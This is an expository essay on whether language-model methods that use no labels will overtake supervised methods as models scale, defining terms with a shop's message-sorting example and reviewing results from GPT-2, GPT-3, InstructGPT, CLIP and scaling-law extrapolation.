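# Will Unsupervised Language-Model Methods Overtake Supervised Ones as Models Scale?

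## What counts as unsupervised, and what overtaking would mean

Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, and as they have grown larger they have become better at tasks for which they were given no worked answers. Some researchers infer that methods using no labels will overtake methods trained on labels. For example, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, found that training on labels still worked better on some tasks, but they expected this to reverse once models have broad superhuman abilities.

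The answer depends a good deal on what "unsupervised" and "overtake" mean. Published papers use "unsupervised" for several different arrangements, some of which rely on millions of human judgements, and "overtake" can refer to at least three comparisons.

A label is a judgement, attached to an example, about what the right output is. Suppose a shop wants to sort thousands of messages into complaints and queries. If a clerk reads "My parcel arrived crushed" and writes "complaint" beside it, that word is a label. A supervised method learns from the messages and the clerk's labels, while an unsupervised method has only the messages. The shop needs some labelled messages to test either method. Researchers call the answers that a test treats as correct its gold labels. A method is supervised if researchers use gold labels to build or adjust it, but not if they use them only to test it.

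### From predicting text to sorting messages

The first stage of training, pretraining, consists of predicting the next word. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, introduced the model GPT-2 and described this as unsupervised estimation of how probable a text is. They treat a text x as a string of symbols s₁ to sₙ (words or pieces of words, usually called tokens) and write its probability as a product:

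p(x) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The model computes each factor, the probability of a token given everything before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is the correct answer. For that reason, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, call the method self-supervised and keep "unsupervised" for older techniques, such as training a network to reconstruct its input. The distinction matters little here, since neither kind of method needs human annotation.

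A model that has had only this training is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given. Given a customer's complaint, it may well write another paragraph of complaint, since such texts tend to continue that way. To make it classify the complaint, the user has to write a text whose most likely next word is the category, such as an instruction to classify the message, followed by the message itself and then "Category:". This is called zero-shot prompting, while few-shot prompting also puts some already classified messages before the new one. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPT-3, gave these terms their usual meaning. Few-shot prompts typically contain 10 to 100 examples, zero-shot prompts contain none, and neither method changes the model's parameters. Supervised fine-tuning changes the parameters by training the model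 further on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them.

Most users never use a base model directly, because developers follow pretraining with post-training, which turns the model into an assistant. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test base models for reasoning, describes the usual steps. In instruction tuning, the developer collects instructions paired with good responses and trains the model to predict each response from its instruction, scoring only its predictions of the response. Preference tuning typically uses people's comparisons of two responses. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely.

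Instruction tuning is closer to pretraining than the word "supervised" suggests. If a sorted message is written as a string with its category at the end, predicting the label is predicting the next token. Radford and colleagues observed more generally that the supervised objective is the unsupervised one, evaluated on part of the sequence. A labelled example in the pretraining text can therefore teach the task much as it would in a fine-tuning set, though it is diluted among everything else. This makes it hard to decide what counts as unlabelled.

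### Where human labels get in

Human labels can influence the shop's sorter through its pretraining text, post-training, the prompt, and choices someone made using labelled data.

Web text contains many questions printed next to their answers, and translation is the best documented case. Radford and colleagues filtered non-English pages out of GPT-2's training text, but about 10 megabytes of French remained, some of it in sentences that quote a French phrase and then translate it. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) found over 30 million translation pairs, in at least 44 languages, in the training text of Google's PaLM. In small-scale experiments, such bilingual text substantially improved translation, although the improvement shrank as models grew. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports that newer models depend on incidental bilingual text in a similar way.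 PaLM's "zero-shot" translation therefore relied partly on the work of human translators. But nobody put those translations there to train a translation system, so it seems reasonable to keep calling such text unlabelled.

Data that developers add on purpose is different. Between pretraining and post-training, many now add a phase called midtraining, which uses a smaller, more selective set of text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that this text often includes instructions and responses. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), a model needs much less instruction tuning later if as little as 1% of the training samples are instruction data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of models, describes a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens for a model still called Olmo 3 Base. Of those tokens, 5% came from Flan, a collection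 of labelled datasets rewritten as instructions, another 1.1% from a set built for instruction tuning, and almost 14% from synthetic questions and answers. The developers also generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. In a trial run that mixed this material half and half with web text, the model's score on MATH rose by 13.2 points.

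*OLMo-Detect* (2026) records that the Flan data in the preceding generation, Olmo 2, excluded the training, validation and test items of the evaluation benchmarks. This keeps the test answers out of the training data, but the model was still trained on labelled tasks of the same general kind. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the last phase of pretraining, in order to measure what it called true few-shot learning. When Meta tested the effect of adding those sets, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, and by 6.4% on MATH, while the 405-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing. This is consistent with the idea that labels help less as models scale, but it may also be that a model which already does well on a test has little room to improve.

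Post-training adds labels openly and in large numbers. Wen and colleagues report that Meta's earlier Llama 2 chat models used nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preferences. Perhaps none of them concerned a shop's post, but they taught the model to follow instructions and to answer in the requested form, which is much of what the sorter needs. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) turned this into a method. Its researchers trained a model on instructions for many labelled tasks, tested it on a held-out cluster of tasks, and called the results zero-shot. The name fits Brown and colleagues' definition, since the prompt contained no examples.

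Sometimes the task turns up in the post-training data. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, searched the instruction data of two early open chatbots, Alpaca and Vicuna, for examples of the tasks researchers were testing them on "zero-shot". Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of one task, deciding whether a sentence follows from another, and Vicuna scored 10.6% above the base model on it. But Alpaca gained 24.2% on a task for which the search found no examples. Either general practice at following instructions helps, or the search missed some examples, as Li and Flanigan admit such searches often do. Under either explanation, human labels could account for the gain.

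Labels in a prompt are easy to count. If ten sorted messages come before the new one, the prompt contains ten labels. For one comparison, Wen and colleagues filled the prompt with as many labelled examples as would fit, 160 on one task, and rightly reported this as a supervised method. An instruction such as "sort these into complaints and queries" is also written by a person and carries a good deal of information, but it is not a label because it doesn't give the category of any particular message.

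The remaining way for labels to enter a method is through prompt selection, which is the easiest to overlook. If the shop tries twelve wordings of its instruction on 200 sorted messages and keeps the best one, the final prompt contains no examples and the method looks zero-shot, but it has used 200 labels. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) measured how much this can raise accuracy. They tested nine models on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born, with about twelve candidate prompts for each kind. When they chose the prompt using only the five labelled examples the method was supposed to have, accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower than when they chose it using held-out labelled data, as earlier work had done. They concluded that labels used for selection should count towards a method's total, and that a fair comparison is with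 a supervised method given the same total.

In the 2021 instruction-tuning work, the model scored 83.9 on one small test of inference between sentences when it used the prompt wording that did best on the development data, but 64.1 on average across wordings. The validation set had only 56 examples, so part of the difference is probably luck. The same caution applies when a researcher uses accuracy on labelled examples to decide when to stop training.

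### Strictly unsupervised, or only without task labels

Two definitions distinguish these cases. A method is strictly unsupervised if it uses a base model and unlabelled examples, with no human labels for any task added after pretraining. It is without task labels if it uses no labels for the task at hand, though developers may have post-trained the model on labels for other tasks. Labelled data in midtraining, between pretraining and post-training, is harder to classify. Developers add it deliberately and for the same purpose as post-training data, so a model trained on a lot of it is poor evidence for what unlabelled text can do, even if it is called a base model.

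| The shop's sorter | Labels for sorting messages | Labels for other tasks | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, instruction only | None | None | Strictly unsupervised |
| Assistant, instruction only | None, as far as anyone knows | Often very many | Without task labels |
| Base model, instruction chosen on 200 sorted messages | 200 | None | Zero-shot in form, but uses task labels |
| Base model, ten sorted messages in the prompt | 10 | None | Few-shot |
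| Base model, fine-tuned on 5,000 sorted messages | 5,000 | None | Supervised fine-tuning |

Many published zero-shot results belong in the second row of the table because the models people can most easily use, and most want to know about, are assistants. Wen and colleagues report zero-shot scores for base models and chat models separately, and the difference is large enough to matter. Even with a highly optimised prompt, their Llama base models scored about 60% at telling true claims from false ones on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, 50% at picking the better of two replies, and 48% at recognising correct arithmetic solutions. The last two scores are no better than chance. A chatbot's good zero-shot score on such a task therefore does not measure what the underlying model does with unlabelled text and an instruction. A base model's poor score does not prove that the ability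 is missing either, since the prompt may have failed to bring it out.

### Some hard cases

The first case is an instruction-tuned chatbot that receives the shop's instruction and no examples. At best, it works without task labels. Sorting customer messages is a common commercial use, so the developer may well have included labeled examples of it in post-training. If the model is closed, nobody outside the company can check whether it did.

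A base model trained on its own majority vote is a purer case. In *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers each unlabelled question many times, and training rewards the attempts that agree with the most common answer. No person judges the answers, so the method is strictly unsupervised if it starts from a base model. That doesn't guarantee a good training signal. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a bias in the model's majority answer generally cannot be identified without outside supervision. Labels can also enter through the choice of which result to report. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that accuracy under rewards of this kind first rises and then falls, so a researcher who uses gold labels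 to find the peak and then reports it has used those labels for selection.

Suppose a model writes a program and receives a reward when a compiler accepts it. He et al. class this as unsupervised because the reward requires no human effort, but they distinguish such external rewards from those a model derives from its own outputs. The method can be strictly unsupervised, since the compiler's result is not a human label. But the compiler supplies information about right and wrong that comes from neither the model nor the unlabelled text. Success here is therefore direct evidence for the usefulness of a verifier (any outside procedure that tests whether an output is right) and only indirect evidence for the power of pretraining. If the program must also pass tests for which a programmer wrote out the expected results, those results are effectively labels.

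He and colleagues are generous in what they count as unsupervised. They include training on questions and answers gathered from the web and put into multiple-choice form, so that a computer can check the model's replies without an annotator. But people supplied those answers, and using them as an answer key to reward a model is different from training on text that happens to contain answers. Under the definitions above, training against such a key is supervised.

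The last case is a model graded by a second model that learned its standards from human preferences. The first model is learning indirectly from human labels, so it is not strictly unsupervised. If the task is to write helpful replies and the preferences were about helpfulness, those labels are also task labels. Wen and colleagues treat labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o as outside supervision for this reason. Their Llama model reached 65.2% accuracy when trained on GPT-4o's verdicts about which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, and 65.5% when trained on labels from human annotators. They suggest that the human data used in post-training may limit how well commercial chatbots judge such things, as one would expect if the grader's verdicts still depended on that data. If a preference-trained model only grades the final test, it serves as the gold labels and does not make the training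 any less unsupervised.

### Three ways to overtake

U(N) is the score that a method without labels achieves on a model of size N, and S(N, n) is the score of the same model after supervised training on n labels. In the narrowest sense, "overtake" refers to the gap between these scores on the same model, S(N, n) − U(N). The method without labels has caught up if the gap falls to zero as N grows, and has overtaken supervised training if the gap becomes negative.

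An ideally efficient supervised method could never do worse than an unsupervised one, because whoever has the labels usually has the unlabelled examples too and is free to ignore the labels. When a supervised method does lose, the labels were too few or were wrong, or the training made poor use of them, so it matters who made the labels. In Wen and colleagues' test of helpful and harmless replies, a single annotator labelled each training example, whereas the test's gold labels came from a majority vote of four. Beating a method trained on single annotators' labels is a real achievement and may be all a business cares about, but it doesn't show how well supervision would have done with careful labels.

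A buyer would more naturally compare the best system of each kind, whatever its size or origin. Brown and colleagues presented GPT-3 this way. With a few examples in the prompt, it answered 71.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, matching or beating every fine-tuned system that worked without access to documents. Those systems were different, smaller models, and Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning GPT-3 to later work. A buyer could use their result to choose a system, but it didn't establish whether labels had stopped being useful, because nobody had yet trained the largest model on any. The result also wasn't label-free, since the prompt contained labeled examples. This kind of comparison also disadvantages strictly unsupervised methods, because developers put most of their effort into post-trained assistants, and the best strictly unsupervised system may be one that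 nobody has built.

On the third reading, the question is how many labels the supervised method needs to match the unsupervised one. This number is the smallest n for which S(N, n) is at least U(N), including the labels used for selection, as Perez and colleagues recommend. It is useful when there is no single yes-or-no answer. For instance, when Wen and colleagues trained Claude 4 Sonnet to judge replies, their unsupervised method beat training on 512 human labels but lost to training on 5,000, so whether it has "overtaken" supervision depends on how many labels one can get. For the shop, with one clerk and a free afternoon, the practical limit might be 500. A hospital coding its records and a company with an annotation budget in the millions have different limits.

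These readings can give different answers about the same models. Suppose a small model sorts 88% of the messages correctly without labels and 90% with as many labels as it can use, and needs 200 labels to match its score without them. A larger model sorts 95% correctly without labels and 97% with them, but needs 20,000 labels to match its score without them. On the same-model reading, nothing has changed, because the gap is still two points. On the label-budget reading, labels have become much less worth collecting, because it takes a hundred times as many to match the unsupervised method, and most shops would stop collecting them. If only the larger model's developers can fine-tune it, and they have no interest in this task, the best sorter anyone can buy may be the one without labels, even though the same model would score two points higher with them.

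## The argument from scale and the early results behind it

In the shop example, labels added two points at both model sizes. People who expect unsupervised methods to win think such a lead is temporary, because models are still growing. Their argument, which they rarely state in full, has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Language models, and the collections of unlabelled text they learn from, will keep growing.
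2. As they grow, they do better at tasks for which they have no labels.
3. Labels mostly bring out what a large model already knows, which researchers call elicitation, and teach it little that is new.
4. The improvement without labels continues until the gap to supervised methods has gone.

Conclusion: methods that use no labels will catch up with supervised methods and then pass them.

Most of the early evidence concerns the empirical question of whether performance without labels rises with model size, though a rise on average can hide tasks that don't improve. The expectation that models will keep growing is a forecast about budgets, chips and text, and it depends on there being enough good text left to learn from. Researchers can also test the claim about elicitation, for instance by checking whether a handful of labels works nearly as well as thousands. But that claim holds only if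 the text already contains the standard for a right answer. A model may have learned a great deal about damaged parcels but not whether a particular shop files refund requests as complaints or queries.

The boldest assumption is that unsupervised methods will keep improving until they close the gap with supervised ones, whose scores can also rise. Suppose that three models of increasing size sort 70%, 80% and 88% of the messages correctly without labels. If the same models score 85%, 92% and 97% with labels, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 9. If they score 80%, 90% and 98%, it stays at 10. The unsupervised scores are the same in both cases, so rising unsupervised scores alone do not establish that the gap is closing. Even if it closes, an unsupervised method can overtake a supervised one only if the supervised method's labels are scarce, wrong or badly used.

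### First signs in 2018 and 2019

OpenAI designed its first GPT model, in 2018, for fine-tuning. According to its post on the model, OpenAI pretrained it on a few thousand books, about 5 gigabytes of text, then trained it on labelled examples for each task. The researchers also tried the pretrained model on some tasks without fine-tuning. To judge whether a sentence from a film review was favourable, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. This method was right about 80% of the time. Fine-tuning raised the score by about 11 points to 91.3%, compared with 93.2% for the best earlier system.

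On multiple-choice questions and other tasks, performance without labels rose steadily as the language model improved. Networks with random parameters did no better than chance, which indicates that the ability came from pretraining. But performance without labels was often far below that of the best supervised systems. On question answering, even a simple baseline that slides a window along the passage did better than the language model.

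"Improved" meant trained for longer. According to *GPT* (2018), a set of reading notes on the paper, the researchers measured zero-shot performance as pretraining progressed, so the result was not direct evidence about larger models. OpenAI still gave the main reason to expect more: when human labelling doesn't limit it, learning can grow with the supply of computing power and raw text, and this model had used little of either.

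A year later, Radford and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the models on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The models' performance on tasks they had not been trained for rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size added about the same amount.

GPT-2's best-known result is on CoQA, in which a model answers a series of questions about a passage. The score, F1, measures word overlap with a reference answer and has a maximum of 100. GPT-2 received the passage, the conversation so far and a cue to answer, and scored 55. That matched or beat three of the four baseline systems, all of which were trained on more than 127,000 human-written question-and-answer pairs. The best supervised system, built on Google's model BERT, was close to the human score of 89. Some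 of GPT-2's score also seemed to come from shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage.

GPT-2 did much worse on other tasks. Its summaries of news articles scored 21.4 on a measure of word overlap, while three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. It answered 4.1% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions set. That was over five times as many as the smallest model answered, but systems that could search documents answered 30% to 50%. Its translations into French were slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. The prompts for translation and factual questions contained worked examples, so by the later definition these were few-shot results. Radford and colleagues judged GPT-2's zero-shot performance far from usable in practice.

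They also gave a theoretical reason to expect improvement. Supervised training on sorted messages is next-token prediction scored only on the categories, so a model that predicts the whole text as well as possible, reaching the global minimum of the unsupervised objective, also reaches a global minimum of the supervised one. The only difficulty is then whether training can reach that minimum, and in their preliminary experiments models learned much more slowly this way than under explicit supervision. The argument is sound for the setting they describe, which they call "slightly toy". But real web text may never contain the shop's task, or may contain it with someone else's categories, and then perfect prediction of the text does not determine how the shop wants its messages sorted.

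### GPT-3 against fine-tuned systems

Brown and colleagues extended the range of sizes a hundredfold. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested each zero-shot, one-shot (with a single example) and few-shot. The table compares the largest model, GPT-3, with the best fine-tuned systems of the time. SuperGLUE is a collection of eight tests of language understanding. In WiC, one of the eight, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing scores 50%.

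| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (% correct) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 without documents, 68.0 with them |
| CoQA (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| SuperGLUE (average) | 58.2 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| WiC (% correct) | – | – | 49.4 | 76.1 |

(The zero-shot and one-shot averages for SuperGLUE come from its development set, the few-shot average from its test set.)

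The CoQA results fit the argument from scale best. GPT-2 had scored more than 35 points below the best fine-tuned system, while GPT-3, also without examples of the task, was about 9 points behind. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 was ahead even with only an instruction, beating the 60.5% of T5, a Google model fine-tuned on the task after extra pretraining aimed at question answering. But T5 had only 11 billion parameters, and the GPT-3 model closest to it in size, with 13 billion, scored 41.8% zero-shot, below the 50.1% of a fine-tuned T5 without the extra pretraining. The comparison is rough because the two families differ in other ways, but it suggests that fine-tuning on labeled data still gave better results at equal size, and that a model needed to be some sixteen times larger to match it without labels.

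WiC shows the opposite pattern. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, although Brown and colleagues tried several wordings, whereas a fine-tuned BERT with roughly 300 million parameters scored 69.6%. Fine-tuned models also led by wide margins on DROP, a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic (89.1 against 36.5 for few-shot GPT-3), and on English exams for high-school students (90.0% against 46.8%). GPT-3 was strongest at recalling facts and completing passages, which both resemble pretraining, and weak at comparing two pieces of text. Brown and colleagues thought this weakness might arise because the model reads only from left to right, in which case adding parameters would be an inefficient way to fix it.

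*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), an outside assessment, concluded that GPT-3 beat the best explicitly trained models on some tasks but not on others, including SuperGLUE. A new model can set a record among systems that use few or no labels and still score below fine-tuned ones. When GPT-3 chose endings for short stories, its zero-shot score of 83.2% was about 10 points above earlier zero-shot results, but even its few-shot score of 87.7% was 4.1 points below the best fine-tuned system. For later models such as Google's PaLM (2022), beating earlier few-shot results likewise shows that prompting has improved, but only a win over fine-tuned systems is evidence that it has overtaken supervision.

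GPT-3 may also have been trained on some of the tests, because a bug in the filtering left test material in its training text. Brown and colleagues re-scored the model on the examples without this overlap, and the results hardly changed for most benchmarks.

### How far few-shot results are unsupervised

GPT-3's few-shot scores depend on labels in the prompt and on labels used to choose the evaluation settings. Each prompt contained 64 labelled training examples for TriviaQA and 32 for each SuperGLUE task. More examples did not always help, so where a separate labelled development set was available, Brown and colleagues tried several numbers of examples on it and used the best number for the final test. On a few multiple-choice tests, they also used the development set to choose the scoring formula, which affects the zero-shot scores too.

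On the overall SuperGLUE score, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat a BERT model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples. With no examples, GPT-3 averaged 58.2 on the development set, well short of that BERT model's 69.0 on the test set, so its win depended on the few labels in the prompt.

Scores for the smaller models show how the value of those labels changed with size.

| Parameters | TriviaQA: zero-, one-, few-shot | SuperGLUE: zero-, one-, few-shot |
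|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.2, 4.2, 7.0 | 40.6, 54.4, 50.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.7, 26.5, 32.1 | 49.6, 57.8, 60.0 |
| 6.7 billion | 38.7, 44.4, 51.6 | 52.3, 59.7, 63.6 |
| 13 billion | 41.8, 51.3, 57.5 | 54.4, 64.3, 66.9 |
| 175 billion | 64.3, 68.0, 71.2 | 58.2, 68.9, 73.2 |

Every column rises, as the argument from scale requires. But if labels were losing their value, the few-shot scores should have drawn closer to the zero-shot ones. On SuperGLUE the gap grew from 9.6 points for the smallest model to 15.0 for the largest. Part of this gap is an artefact. Without examples, the models scored zero on WiC, where guessing would give 50, presumably because they did not answer in the expected form. That lowers the zero-shot average by about six points at every size, so it does not explain the growth. On TriviaQA the gap grew to 15.7 points at 13 billion parameters and then fell to 6.9. Brown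 and colleagues observed that such gaps often grow with size, and took this as a sign that larger models learn better from a prompt. It also means that larger models were getting more out of labels, at least out of small numbers of them.

The few-shot results are better evidence for elicitation. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 14.4% with no examples to 41.5% with 64. Those examples can hardly have contained the facts needed for hundreds of other questions, so the model must have learned many of the answers during training and used the examples to work out what kind of answer was wanted. Examples also helped on LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage. Without them, nothing indicates that the word must end the passage, so a language model may choose one that continues the sentence. With examples in a fill-in-the-blank format,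 GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%, compared with 68.0% for the previous best system. The smallest model's accuracy fell by almost 20 points with the same format, so apparently only large models can use examples in this way.

Brown and colleagues were unsure whether this explanation applies to every task. They thought GPT-3 must have learned to translate during pretraining, but might be learning artificial tasks, such as unscrambling words, from the prompt.

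### The scaling hypothesis

By 2021, textbooks and introductions for other fields were describing the link between model size and performance without labels. *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) said that more parameters seemed to be the key to better results without fine-tuning. The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave the broadest version of this view in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay published in response to GPT-3. Gwern had expected returns to diminish at around 100 billion parameters and was surprised that they had not.

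The essay distinguishes two hypotheses. The strong one is that once researchers have found an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. The weak one, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, is that researchers still have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one, although each part can then be scaled up.

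Gwern's argument for the strong version is about what a model must learn to keep improving its predictions. The essay measures error in bits per character, with random guessing at 8 and people at about 0.7. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces the error to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. After that, the gains are tiny but important. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, would reduce the error by less than 0.02 bits per character, but any reader would notice the difference. Gwern argues that most of the remaining gap between a model and a person comes from mistakes about logic, causes and other people's intentions, such as predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer. The model would have to understand what the text is about to stop making those mistakes.

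This makes it plausible that unlabelled text can teach much more than grammar and facts. Gwern also listed reasons for doubt. The necessary text might not exist, the models might need to be impossibly large, or they might keep absorbing surface detail without learning to reason. The essay treats GPT-3 as strong evidence against these worries because GPT-3's prediction error was still falling along the expected curve.

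But the hypothesis is about what a model can learn, and it does not imply that labels become useless. A model could understand the shop's messages perfectly and still need to see how the shop sorts them. The essay cites earlier work in which "the curves cross", meaning that a neural method starts behind a rival and overtakes it as data grows, but those curves compare learning methods, not training with and without labels. Gwern did not expect labels to disappear. The essay pictures unsupervised learning as the cake and supervised learning as the frosting, and speculates about far larger models with "supplementary supervised learning" inside a system that also learns by reinforcement. An editor's note from 2025 confirms that this is roughly what happened.

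### A sceptic's case

The most detailed early criticism came from nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger and machine learning practitioner, in *GPT-3*, a post written immediately after the paper appeared. The post described GPT-3 as just a bigger GPT-2. One commenter replied that this made the result important, because the GPT-2 paper had predicted that the same design would become more capable with size, and now it had. nostalgebraist did not dispute the trend, but objected that spending a few days labelling examples of the exact problem usually produced better results than anything achievable without them. Few-shot prompting replaced that work with a search for the right prompt, generally performed worse and needed a much larger computer. A fine-tuned model of GPT-3's size would presumably have outperformed few-shot prompting by even more.

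Both sides agreed that large models know a great deal, but they disagreed about what follows from it. If labels merely bring out knowledge a model already has, a believer in scale will say that some cheaper method, such as a better prompt, can eventually replace them. A sceptic can reply just as reasonably that if a few hundred labels are enough to bring the knowledge out, there is little reason to give them up. On that view, larger models make supervision more productive, so premise 3 counts against the conclusion.

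The two sides also read the graphs differently. To nostalgebraist, many of the few-shot curves looked nearly flat at 175 billion parameters, and a larger model seemed unlikely to close the gap with fine-tuning. Another commenter answered that several tasks had shown no progress until a certain size and then improved suddenly, so a flat curve might only mean that the model was still too small. The paper's figures show both patterns. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the six smallest models scored between 47% and 56%, close to guessing, but the 13-billion-parameter model reached 60.6% and the largest 72.9%. On ReCoRD, where the model fills a blank using a news passage, few-shot accuracy was 88.9% at 13 billion parameters and 89.0% at 175 billion, against 92.5% for the best fine-tuned system. Nobody could tell from the curves alone which pattern a given task would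 follow, because there were only eight models and some of the tasks had small test sets.

A commenter reported that someone had closed half of GPT-3's gap on WiC by rewriting the prompt, without any fine-tuning. If so, the flat curve on that test reflected a poor prompt as much as a missing ability. This somewhat helps the argument from scale, unless the prompt's writer used labelled examples to choose it.

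### The turn to human feedback

Brown and colleagues themselves predicted, when discussing GPT-3's shortcomings, that scaling pure self-supervised prediction of text would probably run into limits, partly because the training objective weights every token equally, regardless of importance. The remedies they suggested included learning the objective from people.

OpenAI took that course two years later with *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 post-trained on human demonstrations and preferences. The two models had the same architecture, and the only difference was the added training on this human data. Human evaluators found InstructGPT's outputs more appropriate than GPT-3's, and it followed explicit constraints in an instruction more reliably.

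A sceptic can point out that the company that had done most to show what unlabelled text could achieve chose to improve its largest model with human labels, and that other developers followed. A believer in scale can reply that the human data worked so well because pretraining had already supplied the abilities, and that the data was general, so someone can ask InstructGPT to sort messages without providing any labels for that task. Both points are fair, since human labels became a standard part of training even as labels for each separate task became less necessary.

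The comparison between the two models cannot show whether the need for human data would have faded with further growth, because it held the architecture fixed and did not measure a trend. After InstructGPT, however, a rise in zero-shot scores from one OpenAI model to the next could no longer be attributed to larger-scale pretraining alone, since human feedback could also have contributed.

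## How a shrinking gap can be extrapolated, and when the lines cross

The curves for GPT-3 stopped at 175 billion parameters, and believers in scale and sceptics extended them in different directions. Researchers usually extend such curves with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to small models and use to predict larger ones. A common form is a power law with a floor:

error = floor + coefficient × scale^(−exponent)

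Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of text or the compute (arithmetic operations in training). The floor is the error that remains however large the model becomes. Some of it may come from mistakes in the gold labels, which make correct answers look wrong, and some from information the method never receives, such as the shop's rule about refund requests. The coefficient is the error above the floor at scale 1, and the exponent sets how fast that error shrinks as scale grows. With an exponent of 0.3, a tenfold increase in scale roughly halves it.

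### A worked example

Suppose that s is a model's size relative to the smallest one tested, and that these formulas, whose numbers are invented, give each method's error on the shop's messages:

- without labels: 0.06 + 0.34s^(−0.3)
- with labels: 0.04 + 0.11s^(−0.3)

The gap is the first error minus the second, which is 0.02 + 0.23s^(−0.3).

| Size s | Error without labels | Error with labels | Gap in points |
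|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 15.0% | 25.0 |
| 10 | 23.0% | 9.5% | 13.5 |
| 100 | 14.5% | 6.8% | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.3% | 5.4% | 4.9 |

(The gaps come from unrounded errors.)

The gap shrinks at every step but never goes below 2 points, the difference between the two methods' floors. With scale, labels lose most of their value here, but the unsupervised method never overtakes the supervised one.

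That mistake is easy to make from the data. On a chart with size on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through the gaps at 10 and 100 reaches zero a little above s = 2,000, where the true gap is still more than 4 points. The ratios between successive gaps are a better clue. They are 54%, 57% and 63%, whereas with equal floors they would all be 50%. Real measurements are rarely precise enough to show such a difference clearly.

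Now suppose that bad labels raise the supervised floor from 0.04 to 0.08. The gap becomes −0.02 + 0.23s^(−0.3), which is zero when s = (0.23/0.02)^(1/0.3), or about 3,400. Beyond that size the method without labels leads, eventually by almost 2 points. If the supervised floor were 0.07, the lines would cross at about 35,000 instead. A one-point change in the floor, which nobody can observe directly, therefore moves the crossing about tenfold.

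When the two exponents are equal and the supervised method starts ahead, the lines cross only if the supervised floor is higher. With different exponents, the lines can cross and then cross back, but at large enough sizes the method with the lower floor does better.

### Starting from the same model

The main objection to forecasts of a crossing is that there is no reason to expect a higher error floor for supervised methods than for unsupervised ones, since a method with correct labels can always ignore them. If both methods start from the same pretrained model and unlabelled text, the supervised method can gain whatever the unsupervised one gains from scale. It can then compare a version that uses the labels with one that ignores them, testing both on held-back labelled examples, and keep the better one. Only chance error in that test can leave it worse off. With 500 held-back messages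 and accuracy near 90%, the standard error of a measured accuracy is about 1.3 percentage points.

The image model CLIP is an unusually clean example, because its versions with and without labels are otherwise almost identical. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures from the web and their accompanying text. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for a text, and training makes the lists similar for true pairs and dissimilar for mismatched ones. To classify a picture without labels, the user writes a sentence for each category, such as "A photo of a dog", and chooses the category whose sentence has the list most similar to the picture's.

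These sentences act as a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of the picture. The researchers could therefore train a second linear classifier on the same features, using labelled pictures. They reasoned that, with enough labels, the second classifier's accuracy is roughly an upper bound on CLIP's accuracy without labels. The zero-shot classifier scored 10 to 25 points lower on most datasets and came within 3 points on only five datasets.

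A supervised method can still lose if it has too few labels. On average, zero-shot CLIP matched a classifier trained on four labelled pictures per category. A sentence names the category directly, whereas one photograph of a dog on a lawn could be an example of a dog, a lawn or a sunny day. The median number of labels needed to match zero-shot CLIP was 5.4 per category, but on two datasets a single example was enough to beat it, while another needed an estimated 184. The researchers also tried starting from the zero-shot classifier and penalising the few-shot one for moving away from it. When they tuned the strength of the penalty, the best setting was often so strong that the result was the zero-shot classifier, which means the procedure had ignored the labels, the possibility raised in the objection.

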